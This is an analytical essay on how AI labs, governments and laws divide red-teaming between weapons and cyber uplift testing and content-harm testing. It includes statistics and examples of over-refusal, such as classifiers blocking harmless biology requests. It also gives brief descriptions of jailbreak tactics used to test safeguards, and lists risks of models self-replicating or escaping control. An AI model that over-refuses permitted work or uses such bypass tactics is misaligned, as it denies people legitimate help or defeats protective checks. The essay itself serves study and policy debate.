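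The CB-2 judgments became harder during 2026. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

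The results for Mythos 5.2 in November show why such decisions are hard to check. Teams worked on safe stand-in projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. On the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new or important. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes these figures and agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed the decision.

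He has a point, because the two main results measure different things. Time saved rose sharply while feasibility stayed low, and Anthropic had to decide which mattered more. Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Experience with better models may well justify revising the threshold, but revisions make successive judgments harder to compare.

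The decision also depends on whether a lab must show that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold then in force. OpenAI reasoned the same way in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's evidence as still preliminary.

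Under this approach, a lab takes precautions unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, so a noisy test leads to more caution. With CB-2, Anthropic instead made its best judgment, acknowledged its doubts and went ahead. An important difference is that the generally available Claude models of 2026 already had biological safeguards. Even so, two labs with the same results could make opposite decisions if one required proof of danger and the other required proof of safety.

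### The content test

A content test starts from an existing rule. In Policy Vulnerability Testing, Anthropic starts with a topic in its usage policy, such as radicalisation, on which it has worked with the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. Outside specialists write prompts, which Anthropic turns into a large automated test. It then makes fixes and checks whether they worked. In 2024, Anthropic already used this process for elections and hoped to extend it to other subjects.

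OpenAI followed this loop with DALL-E 3, an image generator it released in 2023. Outside testers were free to look for any kind of problem, and they found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took some of their prompts and had GPT-4 write many more like them. DALL-E 3 received its instructions through a language model, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model refused each bad request or rewrote it enough to comply with policy. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testers normally record the prompt, the reply, the type of harm and a risk level, which makes findings easier to reuse in this way.

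Grading is harder when the same request is acceptable from one person and harmful from another. For example, either a worried parent or a stalker might ask how to track a phone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists separate tests for single harmful requests, ambiguous contexts and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *Research and releases* index of recent work includes a study of automated red-teaming for cases in which acceptable use depends on context.

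The same index describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for evaluation. This can save a lot of grading, because most conversations contain no violation. But if a lab selects difficult or suspicious conversations, violations will be more common among them than in ordinary use, and the lab has to correct for that before it estimates how often users encounter violations.

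Before launch, the lab runs its tests on the new model and compares the results with those for older models. Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall score would have hidden these changes, which a team needs to know about to decide what to fix.

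Fixing a failure does not always require retraining the model. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the safety instructions that Anthropic adds to each conversation on claude.ai, its public chat service, improved the results. The violation rate therefore depends on the product as well as the model. A business that uses the same model without those instructions may see more violations.

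### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so labs also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They write a second set of prompts on sensitive but legitimate subjects and count how many the model refuses. The card for Opus 4.6 pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and has a harder version of each set. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

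A model can do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A general increase in willingness to do security work would explain both results. Someone who saw only one of them could call the model better or worse, depending on which one they saw.

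Classifiers cause over-blocking too, and at Anthropic much of it has come from national-security safeguards. Mythos 5.1 itself rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 blocked some harmless or borderline work because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It continued to bar dual-use work in virology and toxicology. If a cut that large was right, most of the biology requests Anthropic had been blocking were acceptable.

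Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60 per cent fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. When it blocks a request, the user still gets a reply from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The drop in blocks could mean that the classifiers had become more accurate or more lenient. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which suggests greater accuracy, but this is the company's own assessment.

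### Two invented results

Suppose a lab sends 1,000 prompts about self-harm to a new model and two replies break policy. The measured violation rate is 0.2 per cent, but with so few violations the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. If users later send 5 million similar requests, the model would give about 10,000 bad replies at the measured rate, but the range across the interval is roughly 1,200 to 36,000.

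The lab can start fixing the problem without knowing where in that range the true value falls. Its policy already forbids both replies, and staff can read them and look for the cause. Staff may disagree about how urgent the problem is or how much over-refusal to accept in fixing it, but they seldom disagree about whether the two replies were wrong.

Confirming the repair is harder than making it. If the lab runs another 1,000 prompts and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which is more than the 0.2 per cent the lab first measured. This follows from a rule of thumb that the upper limit after a clean test is 3 divided by the number of prompts. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, the lab would need about 30,000 prompts with no violations. This is one reason automated variations are useful for content testing.

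Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 50 novices complete a safe laboratory-planning task with the model, and 5 of 50 complete it with only a search engine. The success rates are 20 and 10 per cent, so the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is 2. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\exp\left(\ln 2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}-\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{50}}\right)$$

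which runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The model may have made people slightly worse at the task, or more than five times better.

If the lab tested 200 people in each group and got the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between about 1.2 and 3.3, and the lab could be fairly sure that the model helped. But it would still have to decide whether doubling a low success rate is "material", whether novices resemble the attackers it fears, and whether success at planning a safe task is good evidence that someone could build a weapon.

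A numerical rule set in advance would remove some of the argument. Gupta and colleagues' rule applies to differences in marks, not ratios, but we can use its logic here. In the invented trial with 50 people in each group, the rise of 10 percentage points is exactly a tenth of the scale, so it meets the size requirement, but it isn't statistically significant. The verdict would therefore be "no material uplift", even though the best estimate is that the model doubled people's chances. A lab that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger would act on this result.

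Fixing the self-harm replies might take some extra training and a new instruction, but a decision that a model has crossed a weapons threshold can delay a release or block legitimate researchers. People therefore have stronger reasons to dispute that decision.

### Where the methods meet

Once a lab decides that a model needs safeguards against weapons misuse, it has to test whether they work. This part of the national-security track is much like the content track, and testers can use the same techniques against safeguards for biology and for hate speech. They rephrase requests, invent a legitimate purpose or spread a request across a long conversation, then record which attempts succeed. Anthropic has also automated the process for harmful behaviour in general. One model writes attacks, the company trains the target model to resist them, and the cycle repeats.

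The two kinds of test differ mainly in how much a single successful attack matters. An average over thousands of prompts measures roughly how often ordinary users will get a bad reply. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for one method that works and use it repeatedly, so a low average is not very reassuring if a reliable bypass exists. Anthropic therefore rates bypasses by severity, and it reported no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1.

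Anthropic uses both methods to test for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It includes them in its multi-turn content tests, which check whether the model goes along with a harmful request. It also gives a helpful-only model a simulated campaign to plan and run, and compares the score with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second tier of that threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

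OpenAI took persuasion off its list of severe risks in 2025 and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures could stop a good deal of harm, but none of them tests how persuasive a model is before release. OpenAI did not present them as its only measures, so it may have kept such a test elsewhere. If it did not, moving persuasion from one track to the other also removed the capability test, which is the sort of loss the gap hypothesis predicts.

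## Arguments for separate teams and for joint testing

Both sides accept that some tests need specialists. They disagree about whether the specialists should also have their own managers, deadlines and lists of harms.

### The case for separation

In 2023, Anthropic justified its national-security programme mainly by the time and expertise that such testing takes. A tester who knows no virology cannot tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft likewise report that a language model can grade replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but only specialists can accurately judge replies about CBRN weapons, cybersecurity or medicine.

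Medicine belongs mostly to the content track, though, and other subjects there need experts too. Microsoft's team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as users who have lost a loved one or talk of self-harm. In early 2025 it was writing guidelines for these tests with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The need for rare expertise is therefore a reason to bring experts into both tracks, and doesn't by itself distinguish weapons from other subjects.

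Secrecy distinguishes national-security red-teaming from content-harm red-teaming to some extent. The US government classifies much information about the design of nuclear weapons, and a lab cannot show a general team answers that only people with a clearance may see. Labs also withhold unclassified results, as Anthropic did with its 2023 biology tests.

This is a good reason to restrict who reads the transcripts, but a weaker reason to manage the teams separately. A lab can restrict access to a working answer about a pathogen and still tell its content testers which trick got past the model's refusals. If it withholds the trick as well, the testers may have to rediscover a weakness the company already knows about.

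Defenders of separation can also point out that rare catastrophes and frequent small harms need different measures. Suppose one fault gives 10,000 users a year bad advice, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The second fault causes ten deaths a year on average, but none in most years. A lab that ranks faults by complaints would see the first every day and probably never see the second, so someone has to look for the second without waiting for incidents.

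But a single team can use separate measures for rare and frequent harms, and those categories don't match the split between national-security and content subjects. Self-harm advice is on the content list, yet one bad reply can contribute to a death. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a distinction that doesn't depend on how severe the content is. They think the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker forces it out of the model, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

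Finally, separate teams may protect slow work from launch schedules. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used public reports to study six red-teaming exercises. In two of them, testing lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers in other exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. If one pool of testers does both kinds of work, a manager with a launch next week has a reason to postpone the uplift trial.

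A separate team solves this only if the company waits for its results before launching. If the company releases the model while the trial is still running, the team can keep to its schedule but can no longer influence the release. A rule that makes release depend on the result would prevent this. The labs' frameworks already contain such rules for severe risks, and a lab could write a similar one for slow work on the content track, such as a study of how months of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely people.

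### The case for joint testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that testing a model alone can't show whether a system is safe, because context determines whether a capability causes harm. They propose testing for each risk at three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the model gets facts wrong. A human-interaction test examines whether people believe the errors, which depends on who they are and how the product labels its output. At the systemic layer, researchers look for effects on public knowledge, which depend partly on whether a society has trusted fact-checking institutions.

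The argument for joint testing comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials in closely controlled settings used to check how each part could fail and treat those checks together as a check of the whole system. That approach fails when people and software can interact in many ways. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless next to a picture of a skunk but may be harassment next to a picture of a group of people. If one reviewer checked only the caption and another only the picture, each could correctly pass their part and miss the problem.

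Majumdar and colleagues argue for mixed teams, in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists raise questions of values, and specialists in the field judge the practical effects. They also want tests of the model and tests of the whole system to inform each other. If testers learn that a product will reach children, for instance, they should change what they try on the model, and if they find a new weakness in the model, they should reconsider where the company uses it. The teams would start work before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

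Some evidence suggests that dividing testers can leave a gap, but it concerns the division between AI red teams and the older teams that attack ordinary computer systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging the two. It uses an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, while no cyber paper did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting ordinary software flaws.

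Real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a video-processing service that used generative AI was running an outdated copy of a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and reach the company's internal systems without attacking the model. Tests of the model's replies would have missed this. The gap between national-security and content-harm red-teaming is probably smaller than the literature suggests, since teams do work they never publish, and Microsoft's team covers both.

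Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI differs so much from ordinary software that a merger would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Supporters of this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounties for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that parts that are safe individually can be vulnerable together. This reply applies well to attacks on a product but less well to an uplift trial, where the danger is that the model gives correct, useful help and no part of the system breaks.

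In practice, nobody can test every setting. Ten harms, eight groups of users, five products and four languages make 1,600 combinations. A list of subjects at least ensures that someone tests each of the ten harms. Broad instructions also don't reliably produce broad testing. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time repeatedly attacked the same area because it easily produced harmful replies, so harder areas may have gone untested. A joint team told to test everything could therefore cover biology less well than a biology team would.

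Weidinger and colleagues also divide the work of testing, but by layer. They give developers the main responsibility for capability tests, the companies that build applications the tests with users, and governments and other outside bodies much of the evaluation of systemic effects. Fraud would get a test of the model and a test with potential victims, whether it was classed as a national-security risk or a content harm. The plan still depends on each organisation doing its share, and an application company may assume that the developer has made the model safe.

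Any team that works only before release will miss some effects. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs from later effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce. They would use red-teaming to find out how a system can fail, and field tests to find out how often it fails in regular use. Merging two teams that both test only the model's replies would therefore help less than supporters of joint testing might hope.

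### Does the division rank harms?

Some critics think that when a lab separates national-security harms from content harms, it also ranks them. On this view, the label "national security" brings prestige and money to work on harms that may never happen, while work on stereotypes and abuse that already affect particular groups becomes routine. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) come close to this position. They call current red-teaming "siloed" and complain that many efforts are more concerned with "ungrounded, existential risks than with current, tangible concerns".

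Their worry comes from the history of social media. Platforms first had their own engineers and other employees judge harmful posts, and these employees often underestimated what women, ethnic minorities and sexual minorities faced. The platforms later handed much of the work to contractors, and Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies starting to do the same with red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats a related criticism, that in-house testers favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might name.

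OpenAI's experts on GPT-4 worked on fairness and disinformation as well as weapons. The contrast between months for experts and minutes for crowdworkers therefore reflects the type of tester rather than the track, so it supports the critics less than it seems to.

Published research suggests nearly the opposite of the complaint that researchers neglect content harms. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by whether people would agree that the output in question is harmful. They found 69 papers on what they call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree, and only 19 on consentive risks, such as leaked private data, where people agree. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues complain that researchers spend too much effort on outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts.

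These counts are inconclusive. A question about how to build a bomb also counts as dissentive, so the two categories don't match the two tracks. Academics can study toxic text without a laboratory or a clearance, and a count of papers doesn't measure company budgets. A large number of tests can also cover a narrow range. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, but 14 were about binary gender and occupation, and 60 covered only text. Several bias tests covered gender or skin colour but not age, religion, disability or social class.

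Ranking harms can be reasonable. Someone who thinks a pandemic is a realistic danger has good reason to spend more on testing for biological risks than for rude replies. A joint team would also have to decide how to use its testing time, and as Weidinger and colleagues point out, choosing what to test is always partly a value judgment. A single budget would have the advantage that one person has to make the choice and can be asked to defend it.

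The critics' more serious claim is that the national-security track took resources from the content track. A fall in content testers' share of the total doesn't establish this. Suppose a lab has 40 content testers and 10 national-security testers, and then hires 50 more for national security. The content share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, but the lab still has 40 content testers. If the lab instead moves 15 of them to national security, it has clearly displaced content work. Displacement can also happen more slowly, if all 40 stay but the number of launches doubles from four to eight, so that each launch gets half as much attention.

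To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need staff numbers and testing hours for each track over several years, and the number of products and users. They would also need some sign of what the lab would have done otherwise, such as a rejected budget request or a content test cancelled to free up staff. Fear of catastrophe may have raised the budget for all safety work. Gillespie and colleagues have no such figures and describe their essay as a set of observations, not an empirical study. The OpenAI board member who put the company's safety staff at about 200 did not break that number down by track.

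### Testing inside model development

A different proposal is to put both kinds of testing close to the people who build the models. OpenAI did this in 2026, when it merged safety with research so that safety work could influence launches earlier, Engadget reported. Testers who are present when training begins can ask the developers to leave out dangerous data. After the model is finished, they can ask only for more training, filters or a delay, all of which are harder to get once a launch date is set.

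TNW criticised OpenAI's changes but makes a similar case. Staff in a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, partly because the people who write the assessments are far from the people who build the models. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

The objection is that developers then judge their own work. Feffer and colleagues warn that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicting interests, while outside teams that might recommend it usually can't enforce it. None of the six exercises they studied led to a model being withheld. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a lab that drops a model early seldom publishes a report about its red-teaming. OpenAI's slowdown of a model in August 2026 also shows that a lab can restrain itself.

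A separate internal team still isn't independent, because the same company pays its members and the same chief executive can overrule them. Separation changes which manager decides on a tester's promotion and whether that manager also has a launch to deliver. This can matter a good deal, but it makes the team only partly independent.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that people who work on safety inside a lab see risks before anyone else but rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. They also warn that the dismissals have made staff afraid to speak, which outsiders cannot easily check. But whether teams work separately or test jointly, early access to a model is of little use to testers who fear the consequences of reporting what they find.

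Embedding also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team, but that senior people spread across product teams are harder to hold to account. OpenAI addressed this by naming Saachi Jain as the head to whom the research leads report. A lab could combine separate and embedded testing by letting testers work with developers from the start and giving the final judgment to someone who isn't responsible for delivering a launch. Feffer and colleagues suggest a similar mix of internal and external testers, provided that the lab must disclose the testers' recommendations and how it responded.

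### Do different skills require different teams?

Specialists from different fields worked in one exercise on the GPT-4 red team, so the need for expertise supports separate teams only if specialists do better work with separate managers and separate lists. Microsoft calls in specialists when its general team cannot judge an answer. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for a merged red team, which would consult psychologists about harm to users' mental health and chemists or virologists about weapons.

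A lab can divide the work of judging replies by expertise without dividing the responsibility for making sure that somebody judges them. For example, it can have virologists judge replies about virology and still make one person answerable for harms that no specialist was looking for.

Suppose, for example, that a man asks an assistant which of his former partner's accounts might still share her location, then asks for a short program that checks one of them every hour. The cyber testers don't flag the program, because any student could write it and it is far below a capability threshold. The content testers don't flag the exchange either, because they see a polite conversation and some ordinary code. Each team applies its own standard correctly, but neither catches that the assistant has given the man a tool for stalking.

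A shared intake would put every finding from both tracks, customer complaints and outside researchers into one queue. Someone on duty would assign the stalking case to an owner before either team could decline it. For sensitive findings, the queue could list only the subject, the severity and the name of someone with access to the details, so sharing it need not reveal secrets.

A named owner for unlisted harms would then look for similar cases that nobody has reported yet. This person would need staff and a source of ideas from outside the company. Kennedy and colleagues describe public exercises that could help, including one with 457 participants from across the United States and another on bias in nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. But in the American exercise, the organisers had already chosen which failures to look for, such as bad advice from a meal planner and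 spoilers from a film guide. Participants could invent new attacks, but a lab that wants to find unlisted harms would also have to let people choose which harms to look for.

The owner could also publish what the lab did not test. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name any significant risk areas the testers knowingly left out. The list would sometimes be embarrassing, but it would stop each team from assuming the other had covered a subject.

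Joint sign-off would require both tracks to approve a launch, so more harmless launches would meet an objection. If each track wrongly objects to 10 per cent of harmless launches, and their mistakes are independent, 19 per cent of harmless launches will meet an objection. Managers may then start to treat objections as a formality. It would probably be better for each track to sign a statement of what it tested and what it left to the other, and to block launches only over serious findings.

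Joint responsibility might still not work. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their proposal would need organisational changes and better tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. At a small lab, losing testing time to meetings might do more harm than the gaps would have. But these arrangements would let specialists keep their expertise, protect their secrets and run long trials, so the need for specialists is not enough reason to divide responsibility.

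### The factual questions

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that someone could, in principle, find out:

- How many serious failures after release come from combinations of user, product and subject, and how many from a single subject that was already on a list? If most come from listed subjects, a lab should improve its existing tests before it reorganises its teams.
- Do the same specialists find more in separate teams than in mixed ones? A lab could divide its experts at random, give both groups the same hours and the same model, and plant known faults, including some that cross subjects.
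- Did testing hours for each content product fall after a lab built its national-security team, and did they fall further than at labs that built no such team?
- Do warnings from embedded testers arrive earlier, and do they change launches more often? A lab would have to record every warning, including those it rejected, because embedded testers may also learn not to raise concerns that their managers will dismiss.

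## How governments, laws and testing firms divide the same risks

In July 2023 the US government put weapons, hacking and discrimination on one red-teaming list. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first of eight commitments, they promised that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team major new models, with "significant attention" to five subjects:

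- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to develop or obtain a weapon
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of letting a model use tools or interact with other systems, including physical ones
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The list describes how a model might contribute to a weapon or a cyberattack, but not how bias does harm or how to test for it. It omits self-harm advice, sexual content and fraud. The companies' promise to protect children is in a separate commitment on societal risks, which also mentions "empowering trust and safety teams".

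The companies also promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that would draw on independent experts. The government therefore wanted specialists but did not tell the labs whether to put them in one team or several.

Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated that their public reports would cover both security and societal risks. But the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*.

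### Who kept the red-teaming promise

Outside researchers eventually did some of the checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in 2024, on 30 yes-or-no items based on the commitments. The scores used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

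Three items concerned whether a company red-teamed internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether it covered all the subjects on the list. The average score on these was 35 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic met all three, while Google, Meta and Nvidia met two. Six companies, including Apple and IBM, met none. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have done tests they got no credit for.

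Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every subject. Bias was not among the missing subjects at the four other large labs, though we would expect it to be if labs were neglecting bias in favour of more dramatic dangers. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had red-teamed for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google's tests covered CBRN and societal risks but not tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework left out autonomy and self-replication.

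The two labs that passed, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both set up separate teams by then, while Microsoft, with its single red team, did not pass. This is only weak evidence against the gap hypothesis, because OpenAI and Anthropic worried about autonomous models early on and might have covered the subject however they organized their teams. Wang and colleagues may also have scored Anthropic less strictly than Google. They justify Anthropic's point by citing its red-teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, without mentioning tool use, the subject on which Google lost the point.

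OpenAI and Anthropic did worse on another item. To get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot company, did so. Google's team carried out reviews before launches, and Inflection's could block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed the item, including several with no known national-security team, which weakens it as evidence for critics who think labs rank content harms lower than national-security risks. Wang and colleagues also complain that this commitment is too vague to judge consistently.

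The researchers' scoring already separated the two kinds of risk. Cohere reported tests for toxicity and bias, but got no point for safety evaluations because the tests didn't cover severe risks such as CBRN. Adobe's research on fairness did not count as AI safety research. Content harms counted under a separate item for reporting on societal risks, but the researchers mostly reserved the word "safety" for severe risks.

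### The British and American institutes

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

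Kyle's department kept responsibility for those issues. He pointed to its work on AI assurance and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing bias and discrimination. Neither amounts to testing the largest models for bias before release, and Kyle named no other body that would do so. This is a government version of the handover problem that the gap hypothesis describes, in which one organisation gives up a subject and another takes over the policy but perhaps not the testing.

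The institute's new remit differs from the labs' national-security track, however. Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes "such as fraud and child sexual abuse". He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Anthropic puts child safety on its content-harm track. The British remit comes closer to separating crime and national danger from everything else. The criminal misuse team might be interested in a stalker who gets help from an assistant, even if both tracks at a lab had overlooked him, although Kyle does not mention stalking.

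It is unclear how much changed in practice. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said in Fortune that its focus had been on security "from the start", but the article's reporter wrote that the institute had also looked partly at societal risks such as misinformation and bias (Meyer, 2025). Hogarth may be right about where most of the effort went, but the founding goal was plainly wider than the new one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said he was "deeply concerned". None of these statements includes the number of people who worked on bias before 2025, so the loss could be large or almost nothing.

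Four months later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. CAISI would evaluate commercial systems and make sure they remained secure. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described it as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

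Lutnick's complaint about censorship suggests a dislike of content rules, but he did not explicitly exclude bias as Kyle had. The change of administration in 2025 strengthened a national-security focus that the American institute had already begun to develop under its old name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. CAISI kept the group, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part.

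CAISI's agreements with the labs are similarly specialised. On 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated "to reflect Trump administration priorities", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That gave at least five large labs an official outside tester for national-security risks.

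The May agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Such versions are nearly useless for estimating how often the public product gives hateful or biased replies, because that product has its safeguards on.

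### What the law requires

Two legal texts from 2025 set out duties for the developers of the most capable models, and both concentrate on severe risks. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. As enacted, it defines this as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

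- the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's single-incident requirement excludes most content harms, however many people they affect. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed 50 deaths but would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

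The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. These can include discrimination, but only if the developer decides that it is serious and widespread enough.

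The European code's list of risks includes manipulation, which most labs' own lists leave out. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, a few months after taking persuasion off its list of severe risks. If it follows the code, it still has to assess whether its models can manipulate people on a large scale. An outside rule can therefore restore a test that a lab might have lost because of how it divides up risks.

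Neither text gives developers much detail on how to run a test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, concludes that on CBRN and cyber misuse, governments have so far mostly required developers to disclose their practices and have seldom prescribed technical measures. The labs' own frontier safety policies became common after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang reports that by April 2026, nearly all the published ones set thresholds for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities.

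Content harms come mainly under laws about the harm itself, which often apply to users, employers or platforms instead of the model's developer:

- **Intimate imagery:** The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms have to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.
- **Child safety:** Criminal law forbids child sexual abuse material. This also makes the subject awkward to red-team, because a tester who gets past the safeguards may have produced something illegal.
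- **Discrimination:** Governments apply existing laws, such as those on discrimination in hiring, to decisions that employers make with AI. Wang and colleagues give this as an example of policy that is much older than the technology.

By December 2026, SB 53, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the American removal duty had all taken effect. SB 53 and the European code require developers to look for severe risks in advance, while the laws on imagery and hiring mostly apply after somebody has published an image or rejected an applicant. Developers still have reasons to test for imagery and hiring harms, including lawsuits and bad publicity, but regulators usually don't expect to see the results.

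Some people defend this difference in timing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends red-teaming and capability thresholds before release for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, it prioritizes quick response and containment. This is sensible for a wave of faked images, which people notice quickly.

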